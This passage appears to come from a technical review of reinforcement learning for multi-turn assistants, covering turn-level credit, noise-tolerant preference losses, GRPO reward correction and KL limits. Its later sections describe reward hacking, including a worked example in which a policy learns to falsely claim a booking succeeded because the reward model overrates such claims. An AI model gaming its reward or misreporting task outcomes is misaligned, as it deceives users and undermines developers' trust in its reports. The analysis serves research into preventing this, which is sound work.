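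The other three methods all worked. Qian and colleagues also compared two scores for the whole conversation, a plain sum of the rewards and a discounted sum that gives more weight to early progress:

| Credit for turns | Score for the conversation | Average result, 4B model | Average result, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Equal | Discounted sum | 0.527 | 0.565 |
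| Future rewards | Discounted sum | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Rescaled | Discounted sum | 0.515 | 0.534 |

Changing the conversation score improved the result by about 0.06 at both sizes. Giving turns different credit lowered the result by 0.01 to 0.04. Travel planning makes up nearly half of the test items, so the averages depend heavily on that environment.

The results probably differ from FACA's because the turn rewards measured different things. In FACA, a question about the budget earns +1 when the traveller answers it, whereas a question in *UserRL* may earn nothing until a later answer is correct. FACA also adds its turn rewards to the outcome advantage, so a turn still gets credit from the outcome when the user's reaction is uninformative. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of reward in the same environment.

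Qian and colleagues also replaced the simulated user with real people in two guessing games. In one game, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 because people gave helpful hints, while the simulator mostly answered yes, no or maybe. Simulated users are often too cooperative, but this one was less helpful than people. Real people took part only at test time, so the result doesn't show how well their reactions would work as rewards.

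### Correcting credit instead of adding a reward

Even a nearly noise-free turn signal can fail as a reward. In *C³*, Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained assistants to answer questions with a search engine and to shop on a simulated website. Fixed rules flagged invalid actions, such as a malformed search command, and search queries that repeated an earlier one. The assistants interacted with tools rather than users, so the results apply to dialogue only indirectly.

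The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method with a value model. Faulty actions often got credit because the task ended well. In one run, 29% of the tokens in flagged turns had positive advantages. The researchers' method, C³, changes only those tokens:

new advantage = −(confidence) × (severity) × (old advantage)

Confidence is the average probability the policy gave to the tokens of the faulty action. Severity is 1 for most faults and 0.5 for a query that nearly repeats another. An advantage of +0.8 on a near-repeat with 90% confidence becomes −0.36. All other advantages stay the same.

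They compared this with using the same flags as penalties:

| Use of the flags | Average accuracy on seven question sets | Questions with a repeated query |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the final reward | 47.8% | 0.16% |
| Penalty at the faulty turn | 47.1% | 0.47% |
| C³ | 50.2% | 0.06% |

Applying the penalty to the faulty turn led to about three times as many repeated queries as applying it to the final reward. One likely reason is that PPO computes a turn's advantage partly from the rewards that follow it, so a penalty for a repeated query at turn 4 can lower the advantages of three good searches before it. MICA deliberately passes rewards back in this way, which makes sense for a question whose benefit appears later but less sense for a mistake made entirely in one turn.

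On the shopping task, success with turn penalties fell from 69% to 11% late in training. The model wrote such long reasoning that 86% of its responses were cut off, while the flagged invalid actions stayed about as common. With C³ and the same training method, success fell only from 66% to 61%. Under a group-relative method similar to GRPO that also penalized faults, success fell from 69% to 40% without C³ and from 71% to 70% with it.

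The improvement in accuracy is less certain. About two-thirds of it came from one of the seven question sets, and C³ lowered accuracy on that same set under the group-relative method. A version that used each token's own probability as its confidence scored 45.2%, below the baseline of 47.6% in that test. The baseline also used outcomes only, according to the paper's main text, but its final reward included the penalty, according to the appendix. If the appendix is right, correcting credit worked better than either penalty, but the experiment didn't test whether the penalties were better than no penalty.

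### When a noisy turn reward is worth using

If errors are random, a turn reward can be very noisy and still beat the outcome. In the trip example, suppose the policy gets the dates right with probability p and a judge of turn 2 has flip rate ε. The number of conversations needed for the difference in turn rewards to reach twice its standard error is

n = 4ε(1 − ε) / [p(1 − p)(1 − 2ε)²]

Setting this equal to the number needed with outcomes gives the highest flip rate at which the turn reward is still more informative. With p = 0.8, and a 90% success rate after the right dates, the limits are:

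| Success rate after the wrong dates | Highest useful flip rate, correct outcomes | Highest useful flip rate, 20% of outcomes flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 41% |
| 75% | 41% | 45% |
| 85% | 46% | 48% |

A developer can therefore accept more noise in the turn reward when the assistant is good at repairing its mistakes. This assumes that the judge is assessing the right thing, which is whether the dates are correct.

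Systematic errors change the comparison because they don't average out. Suppose both kinds of reward estimate how much a reply improves the chance of success. The outcome-based estimate has no systematic error and a variance of v_outcome/n after n conversations. The turn-based estimate has a smaller variance, v_turn/n, but is off by b on average. Its mean squared error is b² + v_turn/n, so it is more accurate only while

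n < (v_outcome − v_turn) / b²

For the first row of the table, v_outcome is 1.31. If v_turn is 0.31 and the turn reward is off by 0.1, the outcome becomes more accurate than the turn reward after about 100 conversations. With an error of 0.02, this takes 2,500. These counts include only conversations in which a similar choice comes up, not the whole training run. One FACA run contained 15,360 conversations, but a rare kind of request might appear in only a few dozen of them. A turn reward may therefore be more accurate for rare situations even when the outcome is more accurate for common ones.

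An error in the size of a reward may only make training slower or faster, but an error in its direction teaches the wrong behaviour. Suppose asking the budget question leads to a suitable booking 80% of the time and immediately offering three hotels does so 60% of the time, but 60% of turn-level labels favour offering the hotels. If the policy tries both equally often, about 80 conversations with correctly recorded outcomes are enough to show that asking the question is better. Adding more turn-level labels with the same bias would only make the policy more likely to skip the question.

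## Training losses and filters that tolerate wrong labels

If errors are random, a developer who knows roughly how common they are can adjust the training loss to account for them without finding the wrong labels. Other methods estimate how reliable each label is, then give suspect labels less weight, reverse them or discard them. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments below tested label noise on single replies, not multi-turn training.

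### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Let m be the DPO margin of a pair, meaning the implicit score of the reply that the label favours minus that of the other reply. The ordinary loss is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), and reversing the label changes m to −m. Label-smoothed DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, hedges between the two possibilities:

S(m) = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m)

Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss on a label by widening the margin m. The smoothed loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2, so training doesn't push the policy to become ever more confident in one label. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used the same loss for reward models and, according to *Provably Robust DPO*, got better results on noisy data than with the ordinary loss.

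Smoothing limits overconfidence but doesn't correct for flipped labels. When a share ε of labels flips at random, the ordinary loss ℓ already averages (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m), where m is the margin under the correct label. This average is already a smoothed loss, so deliberate smoothing smooths it a second time. For a true gap of 1 point, 20% flips shrink the learned gap to 0.57, and smoothing at the same rate shrinks it further, to 0.34.

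Robust DPO, the method in *Provably Robust DPO*, works in the opposite direction. It uses a loss R whose average over the flips equals the clean loss, whichever reply is better:

(1 − ε)R(m) + εR(−m) = ℓ(m)

(1 − ε)R(−m) + εR(m) = ℓ(−m)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates R(−m) and leaves

R(m) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2 and a margin of 1 in favour of the better reply, the three losses are:

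| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| Robust DPO | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

Robust DPO's average, 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, equals the ordinary loss on a correct label.

However, the robust loss has higher variance than the ordinary loss. In this example, flipping a label changes the robust loss by 1.67 and the ordinary loss by 1, so the variance due to flips is 2.8 times as large. At a flip rate of 40%, it is 25 times as large.

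The correction also changes how strongly each label updates the policy. In ordinary DPO, the update is proportional to σ(−m), which shrinks toward zero as the policy learns the label. Robust DPO adds to σ(−m) a constant ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at a flip rate of 20% and 2 at 40%. Because this constant does not shrink during training, a model that can memorise its training pairs can keep widening their margins, including those of wrongly labelled pairs. On average, the larger updates from correct labels outweigh those from wrong ones, but this is reliable only with plenty of data.

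The developer also has to supply the flip rate, and guessing too low is safer than guessing too high. Suppose the true rate is 20% and the true gap is 1. If the developer assumes 10%, the learned gap is 0.72, which is better than with no correction. If the developer assumes 30%, the learned gap is 1.71, and for pairs with a true gap above 1.6 the loss has no minimum, so training widens the learned gap without limit.

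*Provably Robust DPO* tested the method by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores, and the researchers kept only pairs with clearly different scores before flipping 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, reviews from robust DPO averaged 0.99 out of 1, the same as reviews from DPO trained on clean labels. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and smoothed DPO 0.83. When the researchers used a separate reward model, the scores were 0.94 with the corrected loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with no correction. They flipped the labels at random and at a single rate, as the method assumes.

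### Estimating how far to trust each label

A single flip rate treats every label alike, even one that contradicts thousands of others. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead gave every pair its own error term δ. Their method, R³M, models the probability of a label as σ(gap + δ), where the gap is the reward model's score for the preferred reply minus its score for the other. A penalty of λ per unit of δ keeps most of these terms at zero. The best value has a simple formula:

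δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − gap, 0}

Suppose λ = 0.6 and the reward model scores the rejected response 2 points above the preferred one, so the gap is −2. Then δ is 1.6, and the label's push on the reward model falls from 0.88 to 0.6. If the rejected response leads by less than 0.4 points, the label keeps its full effect. Substituting δ into the loss shows that no label can push harder than λ, so a wrong label still pushes in the wrong direction but can't dominate training.

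Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned rewards converge to the true ones if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Their error bound includes s/n, the number of wrong labels divided by the total. If annotators make mistakes at a constant rate of 20%, s/n stays at 0.2 however much data they label, so the proof doesn't guarantee convergence under ordinary carelessness. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, their method still beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarization, as judged by Claude 3, both with the original labels and after some were randomly flipped.

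Some errors come from particular people. In Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that one of their labels matches the consensus. Training alternates between two estimates. Given the current model, the log-odds that a label is right are

gap + log(η/(1 − η))

For an annotator with 80% reliability, the second term is 1.39. If the model's score favors a label by 1 point, the label has a 92% probability of being correct. That probability falls to 60% if the score is against the label by 1 point, and to 17% if it is against it by 3 points. Training then treats each label as correct with that probability, so it mostly reverses the label at 17%. The annotator's new reliability is the average of these probabilities over all their labels.

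Cao and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's preference probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But the model learns its preferences from the same annotators. If most of them favour long replies, the model will too, and the few who correctly prefer a short one will seem unreliable. The researchers added the method to four training losses, including DPO, and report improvements of up to 7.0% in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of single instructions.

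Reliability-weighted DPO (Luo and colleagues, October 2026) gives each comparison its own weight w between 0 and 1, the probability that the label matches the true preference. At w = 1 the pair trains as in DPO, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 it trains as if the label were reversed. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 wherever the model agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly.

Luo and colleagues prove that one label per pair can't reveal a flipped label unless the true gap between the two responses is large. In simulations where only clear-cut labels had been flipped, their method flagged 95% of the flipped labels and less than 1% of the correct ones. When they fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the correct ones, and at most half of the labels it flagged were wrong. Their guarantees don't apply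 to the settings they used for the language model.

Yet the trained policies did well. A reward model compared their replies with those of ordinary DPO trained on unflipped labels:

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label-smoothed DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
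| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Smoothing did worse than no correction, as the double smoothing would suggest, and robust DPO recovered only part of the lost performance even though it was given the true flip rate. The most puzzling result is from PLC-DPO, a recent method that mixes the losses for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie in proportions that depend on the margin. Luo and colleagues used the final model to measure where its corrections went. Flipped labels received 10%, 20% and 30% of the total correction at the three flip rates, the same shares that random correction would give. PLC-DPO held its win rate without distinguishing wrong labels from right ones, so its advantage probably comes from some other effect on training. Both of the top methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped.

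### Discarding suspect pairs

A developer can also drop doubtful pairs, but the model used to filter them has learned from the same labels. If it has learned an error, it will keep the labels that share the error and discard those that contradict it.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, had two reward models filter each other's data. In every batch, each model picks the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. Both see clear pairs before close ones, which keeps them at a similar level. The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's data with some labels flipped at random, then tested them on RewardBench:

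| Training method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Label smoothing | 69.8% | 69.3% | 57.2% |
| Robust loss | 74.0% | 69.2% | 62.8% |
| Two models filtering each other | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

A single model that filtered its data by its own loss reached only 67.6% with 40% flips. Filtering by a peer worked much better, but its lead over the ordinary loss was about as large without flips (11.1 points) as with 40% flips (9.9 points). Errors already in Anthropic's labels may explain part of the lead without flips. The ordering of the pairs also helped, and removing it lowered results by 2.1 to 2.6 points. On held-out pairs from Anthropic's data, the lead at 40% flips was only 1.1 points.

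The researchers knew how many labels they had flipped when they chose to discard 20% of pairs at the two lower flip rates and 30% at the highest. For real data, Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the error rate by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5%.

A filter can help even if it can't identify flipped labels. With a true gap of 1 again, 20% flips reduce the share of labels for the better reply from 73% to 64%. Discarding about a third of the labels that favour the worse reply brings the share back to 73% and the learned gap back to 1, even if the filter picks that third at random and most of them are unflipped labels on close pairs. With no flips in the data, the same filter would inflate the learned gap to 1.43. Filters that drop labels the model disagrees with may therefore work partly by making the model more confident. This also fits Gao, Alon and Metzler's finding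 that a filter based on the true scores didn't help against random flips, because that filter removed close pairs regardless of which reply their labels favoured.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* used a vote among several reward models to judge how strong each preference was. Like a vote among human judges, this removes only the errors that the models don't share.

Some wrong labels may be deliberate. R³M allows for this because it assumes nothing about why a label is wrong. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who flips up to K labels to steer the policy. They analyse a simple class of policies in which the probability of a reply depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. For these policies, the developer can calculate before training how much flipping a label would shift the gradient.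 The defence removes the K pairs with the largest possible shift, without trying to identify the flipped labels. This limits the worst case, but it also removes the pairs whose replies differ most, which are often the most informative. The developer must also guess an upper limit for K.

### Six losses on the same flipped labels

Each of these papers favours its own method, so a comparison on shared data is useful. *CompassDPO* provides one, though it also tests its own method. It trained Pythia-2.8B on single replies from a safety dataset. Its method changes DPO in two ways. After the first 30% of training, it mixes in the reversed loss for a few pairs whose labels the policy strongly contradicts. It also softens the highest losses in each batch so that a few pairs can't dominate an update. Dr. DPO, the closest competitor, trains against a pessimistic estimate of the noise, and IPO replaces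 DPO's loss with a squared error.

| Method | Win rate, no flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Unsafe replies, no flips | Unsafe replies, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| Robust DPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
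| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rates, and a safety classifier counted the unsafe replies. CompassDPO and Dr. DPO had far higher win rates than the other methods at every flip rate, including zero. But CompassDPO's win rate fell 4.8 points when 30% of labels were flipped, the largest drop of any method, while ordinary DPO's fell 2.4. The win rates therefore don't support the conclusion in *CompassDPO* that the method degrades more gracefully as noise increases.

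The other four methods had gained little from preference training even with the original labels, so added flips had little improvement to remove. The model already had a win rate of 41.1% after imitating example answers, and ordinary DPO raised it by only about 3 points. These rows therefore give little evidence of how robust DPO is when it works well. On the larger Llama-3-8B, with no added flips, ordinary DPO reached 69.2%, robust DPO 82.1% and smoothed DPO 59.5%, possibly because robust DPO's constant extra push speeds up learning whether or not any labels are wrong, while smoothing slows it down.

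Softening the highest losses contributed more to CompassDPO's results than mixing in reversed labels. R³M's cap has a similar effect, so limiting the influence of any single label may matter more than guessing whether it is reversed. The size of CompassDPO's lead is uncertain because the researchers appear to have chosen its settings using results on the same test set that measured the lead.

### Correcting the reward in GRPO

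Methods that train on rewards can correct the reward itself. *Noise-corrected GRPO* covers rewards of 0 or 1 and uses two error rates: ρ⁺, the share of failures that the judge marks as successes, and ρ⁻, the share of successes marked as failures. The corrected reward is

r̂ = (observed reward − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

If both rates are 20%, an observed 1 becomes 1.33 and an observed 0 becomes −0.33. True successes then average 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and true failures average 0.

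This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels any shift or change of scale. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. For a success rate of 84% and a flip rate of 20%, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.579, of which the flips account for 0.444. The remaining 0.134 is the variance of the true rewards.

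That subtraction can make the estimated variance negative in small groups. In a group of eight with seven observed successes, for example, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.347, and the method subtracts 0.444. A developer would need to set a minimum variance or pool several groups.

The alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7% accuracy when trained with correct rewards on a set of school mathematics problems. With ρ⁺ = 20% and ρ⁻ = 30%, it reached 53.0% without the correction and 68.5% with it. The researchers suggest that the correction also regularizes training, which would explain why it did better than training on correct rewards.

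A simpler explanation is that the correction only multiplies every advantage by the same number, here 1/(1 − 0.2 − 0.3) = 2, because the method uses the same error rates for every prompt and Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean. Doubling every advantage is equivalent to halving the KL penalty and doubling the scale of the whole objective. A developer could make both changes without estimating any error rate, and they might also have helped the run with correct rewards.

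With a real reward model, the researchers estimated its error rates from problems with known answers. The model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones, and the correction raised Llama's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. All these experiments used mathematics or code, not dialogue, and most conversations have no answer key from which to estimate such rates.

### Which assumptions fail in conversations

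All of these methods work unchanged on last-turn labels, because each label compares two replies to the same transcript. Labels on earlier turns and on whole conversations are harder to correct.

The flip rate probably varies from turn to turn. Suppose judges err on 35% of comparisons at early turns, where they can't yet see what a reply will lead to, and on 5% at late turns. With equal numbers of early and late comparisons, the average is 20%. If a developer uses robust DPO with that average, a true reward gap of 1 becomes a learned gap of 0.47 at early turns and 1.71 at late ones. Training then gives far more weight to how the policy words a booking at a late turn than to whether it asks for the budget at an early one. If judges are wrong most of the time about clarifying questions, correcting for a 20% flip rate still trains the policy not to ask them.

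A method could estimate flip rates from features of each pair, such as the turn number. Luo and colleagues note that one such method, FA-DPO, is reliable only if its model of the errors is right. In their simulations, errors that depended on content were hard to correct. The angle between the learned and true preferences was 0.59 for both ordinary and robust DPO, and 0.57 for Luo and colleagues' own method, when flips were tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Training on correct labels reduced the angle to 0.15.

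Errors within a conversation also tend to occur together. Robust DPO's loss is still correct on average, because that average depends only on each label's own chance of being flipped. But it takes more labels for the errors to average out, because five labels copied from one verdict are either all right or all wrong.

Methods that infer trust from agreement are more vulnerable to errors that labels share. At a flip rate of 20%, the odds that five independent, agreeing labels on the same question are right are about 1,000 to 1. If all five depend on a single judgment with the same 20% error rate, the odds are only 4 to 1. An annotator who misread the traveller's budget at turn 1 and then judged every later turn consistently with that mistake would look very reliable to these methods.

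A filter can discard whole conversations or single turns. If each turn in a five-turn conversation has its own label and each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, only about a third of conversations are free of errors. Even a perfect filter would discard 59% of the correct labels if it removed every conversation that contained a wrong one. Dropping single turns avoids this loss, but a conversation-level label doesn't identify which turn to drop.

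Correct labels are also more likely to look wrong on long conversations. Suppose that one conversation is better than another by half a point at a single turn and equal elsewhere, and that the model's estimate of the difference at each turn has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The model's total will favor the worse conversation by more than a point in 7% of single-turn pairs but in 25% of five-turn pairs. A method with one threshold for all pairs would then discard or reverse many correct labels on long conversations, which may be the ones developers most need for multi-turn training.

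The closest test of noisy labels on whole sequences comes from robotics. Bukharin and colleagues had simulated judges compare stretches of a robot's movement. One kind of judge was short-sighted and gave less weight to steps further from the end. In a five-turn conversation, such a judge with a discount of 0.5 would give turn 2 an eighth of the weight of turn 5. If getting the dates right at turn 2 made one conversation 3 points better, the judge would still prefer another whose closing message was half a point better, since 3/8 is less than 1/2. R³M did better than ordinary RLHF on all three robots under every kind of noise they tried, including this one. The experiment combined label noise with decisions over time, but a robot's surroundings don't reply as a user does, and the researchers didn't vary the length of the sequences.

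Work on dialogue has addressed parts of the problem. *ReSURE* (2025) reduces the weight of unreliable turns in multi-turn training data, but it does so for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies and doesn't use preference labels. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su and colleagues (2016) modelled the noise in users' ratings with a Gaussian process, which attaches a degree of uncertainty to each prediction. Users rated whole dialogues, so the method dealt with unreliable users but did not identify which turns contributed to the rating.

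For current assistants, relabelling a sample at each turn would at least replace the single flip rate with one for each turn. If experts relabel 100 comparisons at one turn and find that 20% were wrong, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Doing this for five turns would take 500 comparisons. The experts would have to see how the conversation continued after each reply. Otherwise they would undervalue the budget question for the same reason the original judges did, and the estimated flip rate would be too low where the labels are worst.

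## Keeping the policy from drifting or exploiting errors in the reward

Better labels and more tolerant losses still leave some errors in the reward. Training pushes the policy toward replies with high rewards, which include both good replies and replies that the reward model scores too highly. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its measured reward by exploiting these errors, without improving on what the reward is meant to measure.

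### How the measured reward can rise while replies get worse

Suppose the reference model gives three kinds of reply to a traveller who wants to book. Half are poor, with a true score of 0, and 49.9% are good, with a true score of 1. The remaining one in a thousand falsely claims that the booking has gone through. Its true score is −2, but the reward model gives it 4 and scores everything else correctly. Under the KL-penalized objective, the best policy depends on the penalty's weight β:

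| β | False claims | Average measured reward | Average true score | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 41.6% | 2.18 | −0.32 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 3.99 | −1.99 | 6.9 |

As the penalty weakens, the measured reward keeps rising, but the true score improves a little and then falls far below its starting point. A developer who checked the reward model on 100 of the reference model's replies would have a 90% chance of seeing no false claims.

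With unlimited data, random flips don't cause this problem because they only shrink the gaps between scores. A stronger KL penalty helps in the table, but Gao, Alon and Metzler found that it generally didn't help against flipped labels.

In a limited dataset, random label flips can also create reward errors that the policy can exploit. Suppose 200 unusual phrasings each make a reply worse, and each appears in only one comparison. At a flip rate of 20%, about 40 of them will be in the reply labelled better, and the policy can learn to use them. With nine labels for each phrasing, the majority label would be wrong for only about four. Extra labels don't help if most judges like the phrasing.

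### A second reward model as a check

Bai and colleagues gave an early demonstration of reward hacking in a dialogue assistant. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against one and used the other only for testing. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used for training scored the policy higher on average than the test model did. Larger reward models were more robust. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, eventually rated policies trained against small reward models as poor.

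Comparing the scores of two reward models trained on separate halves of the data mainly detects accidental errors. If an odd phrasing won its only comparison because of a flipped label, the other half is unlikely to contain the same error. But the same pool of workers labelled both halves, so if they generally preferred confident answers, both models would learn that preference, and their scores could rise together while the replies got worse. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may share failures. The point where the scores diverge is therefore best read as the latest point at which exploitation could have begun.

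Having people compare successive versions of the policy is a more direct check. Bai and colleagues did this and found that the policy had improved considerably, but the workers' preferences didn't match the reward model's predictions. The researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the policy's replies having moved away from those in the reward model's training data. The rewards applied to one reply at a time, so these experiments tested reward errors but not multi-turn training.

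### What a KL limit means for a conversation

In a conversation, the KL penalty builds up over the turns. Lang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the conversations of two policies equals the expected sum of their divergences at each turn:

KL(whole conversation) = E[KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_H]

Here KLₕ compares the two policies' probabilities for the reply at turn h, given the same transcript. The average is over conversations generated by the policy being trained. The formula holds because the probabilities of the user's messages cancel in the ratio of the two policies' transcript probabilities, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum.

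A fixed limit on KL divergence over the whole conversation therefore becomes stricter as conversations get longer. A limit of 20 allows an average of 4 per turn over five turns, but only 1 per turn over twenty. For comparison, always choosing the best of n sampled replies gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n per turn. An average of 4 is enough to choose the best of about 147 replies, and an average of 1 is enough for the best of about six.

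Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. If the same held at every turn, cutting the limit on KL divergence per turn from 4 to 1 would halve the possible gain in reward at each turn.

The KL divergence also doesn't have to be spread evenly across turns. The false claim in the earlier example had a probability of 1 in 1,000, so making it every time adds log 1,000, or 6.9, to the divergence. A limit of 20 would allow that at nearly three turns. If one false claim at the end of the conversation is enough to raise the reward, it adds 6.9 whether the conversation has five turns or twenty. Slightly better replies throughout a conversation add more as the number of turns increases. A fixed limit can therefore restrict real improvement in long conversations while still allowing an exploit that needs only one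 turn.

A penalty with a fixed weight has a similar effect when the whole conversation receives a single reward. Suppose the policy's divergence is 0.5 per turn and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1. The penalty is then 0.25 over five turns but 1 over twenty, which would cancel the entire reward for a successful booking. Scaling the limit with the number of turns avoids this, but lets the policy's conversations drift further from the reference model's as they get longer.

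### Clipping, ensembles, early stopping and fresh labels

PPO and GRPO usually also clip their updates. Let k be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability when the conversations were sampled, and let A be its advantage. Training maximises the average of

min[k · A, clip(k, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A]

where clip keeps k between the two limits. If A is positive and c is 0.2, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the token has become 20% more likely. Clipping thus keeps a single batch from changing the policy too much. But the comparison starts afresh with every new batch, so twenty rounds of 20% increases can make an unlikely token 38 times as likely. Clipping also treats a wrong advantage in the same way as a right one, so it slows reward hacking without preventing it.

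An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models. A cautious version uses the lowest score, so a reply that gets 5 from one model and about 1 from two others gets about 1 overall. This works when the models make different mistakes. If all three overrate false claims because they learned from judges who couldn't check the booking, the lowest score will still be too high. Averaging the scores has the same weakness, which may be why it didn't help on the two-turn conversations that Chen, Liu and colleagues tested.

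Early stopping ends training before the policy learns to exploit the worst errors in the reward. In the three-reply example, training would ideally stop near β = 1, where the true score is highest. Choosing the version with the highest measured reward would instead select the one in the table that exploits the errors most, so finding the right stopping point requires a measure that doesn't share those errors. A developer could use Bai and colleagues' second reward model to detect accidental errors, but would need independent judgments to detect biases common to both halves of the data.

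Fresh labels address errors that arise when the policy starts writing replies unlike those in the original data. Bai and colleagues gave workers updated policies about once a week, collected new comparisons, and retrained the reward models. In a controlled test, they trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's data covered replies mostly from early models, while the second's was split equally among replies from early models, replies chosen by a reward model, and replies from the updated policies. With equal amounts of data, workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

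The final reward model agreed with workers on 74% of comparisons between the early models' replies, but only 67% of those between the updated policies' replies. More of the later labels may have been wrong, since replies of similar quality are harder to tell apart, or the reward model may have had trouble with finer distinctions.

Updating the policy also tended to make its replies less varied, which leaves workers fewer differences to judge. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by using several versions of the policy at once. If workers can't tell that a booking failed, however, new labels will keep rewarding the policy for claiming it succeeded.

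### Training that collapses without wrong labels

A policy can also deteriorate when every reward is correct. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on four tasks with rewards set by fixed rules: choosing between gambles, solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, crossing slippery ice in FrozenLake, and shopping online. With PPO and GRPO, the models first improved on the gambles and Sokoban, then collapsed. Their varied reasoning gave way to fixed, repetitive phrases, which the researchers call an "Echo Trap".

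In several runs, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task changed before the average reward fell. With PPO on FrozenLake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Runs usually didn't recover after the size of the updates suddenly jumped.

The paper presents this as a new problem in multi-turn training, but training also collapsed on the gambling task, which had only one turn, and didn't collapse on the shopping task, which had several. The number of turns therefore can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the shopping task was more stable because the model already had relevant language skills and earned high rewards from the start.

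Their main remedy was to train only on the tasks where rewards varied most between the model's attempts. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping the top 75% of tasks extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. The filter helped GRPO less. Performance also improved when they removed the KL penalty and set the clipping limits to allow larger increases in probability than decreases. Removing the penalty is less risky here than in RLHF, because a rule that correctly checks whether the box is in place leaves the policy little to exploit.

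They also varied how many updates they made before collecting new attempts. Models trained on fresh attempts for every update learned faster and generalised better than those that reused each set for five or ten updates. Since the rewards were correct, the benefit came from keeping the data close to the current policy. Bai and colleagues' fresh comparisons provided both this benefit and new judgments.

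Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a kind of collapse that is harder to notice. The model still varies its reasoning when it repeats a task, but uses much the same reasoning for different tasks. In the trip conversation, the assistant might have ten ways of saying that it will weigh price against convenience, and use them whatever the traveller asks. If X is the input and Z the model's reasoning, the total variety of reasoning H(Z) has two parts:

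H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Developers often monitor the conditional entropy H(Z | X), which measures how much the reasoning Z varies for a given input X. The mutual information I(X; Z), which measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, can fall to zero while H(Z | X) stays high.

To detect whether the model is using templates, the researchers take a piece of its reasoning and calculate how likely the model would be to write it after each input in the batch. If the true input gives the highest likelihood no more often than chance, the model is using templates. Across their runs, one version of this measure had a correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the usual measures of variety. The measure is therefore useful as a warning but far from a precise predictor.

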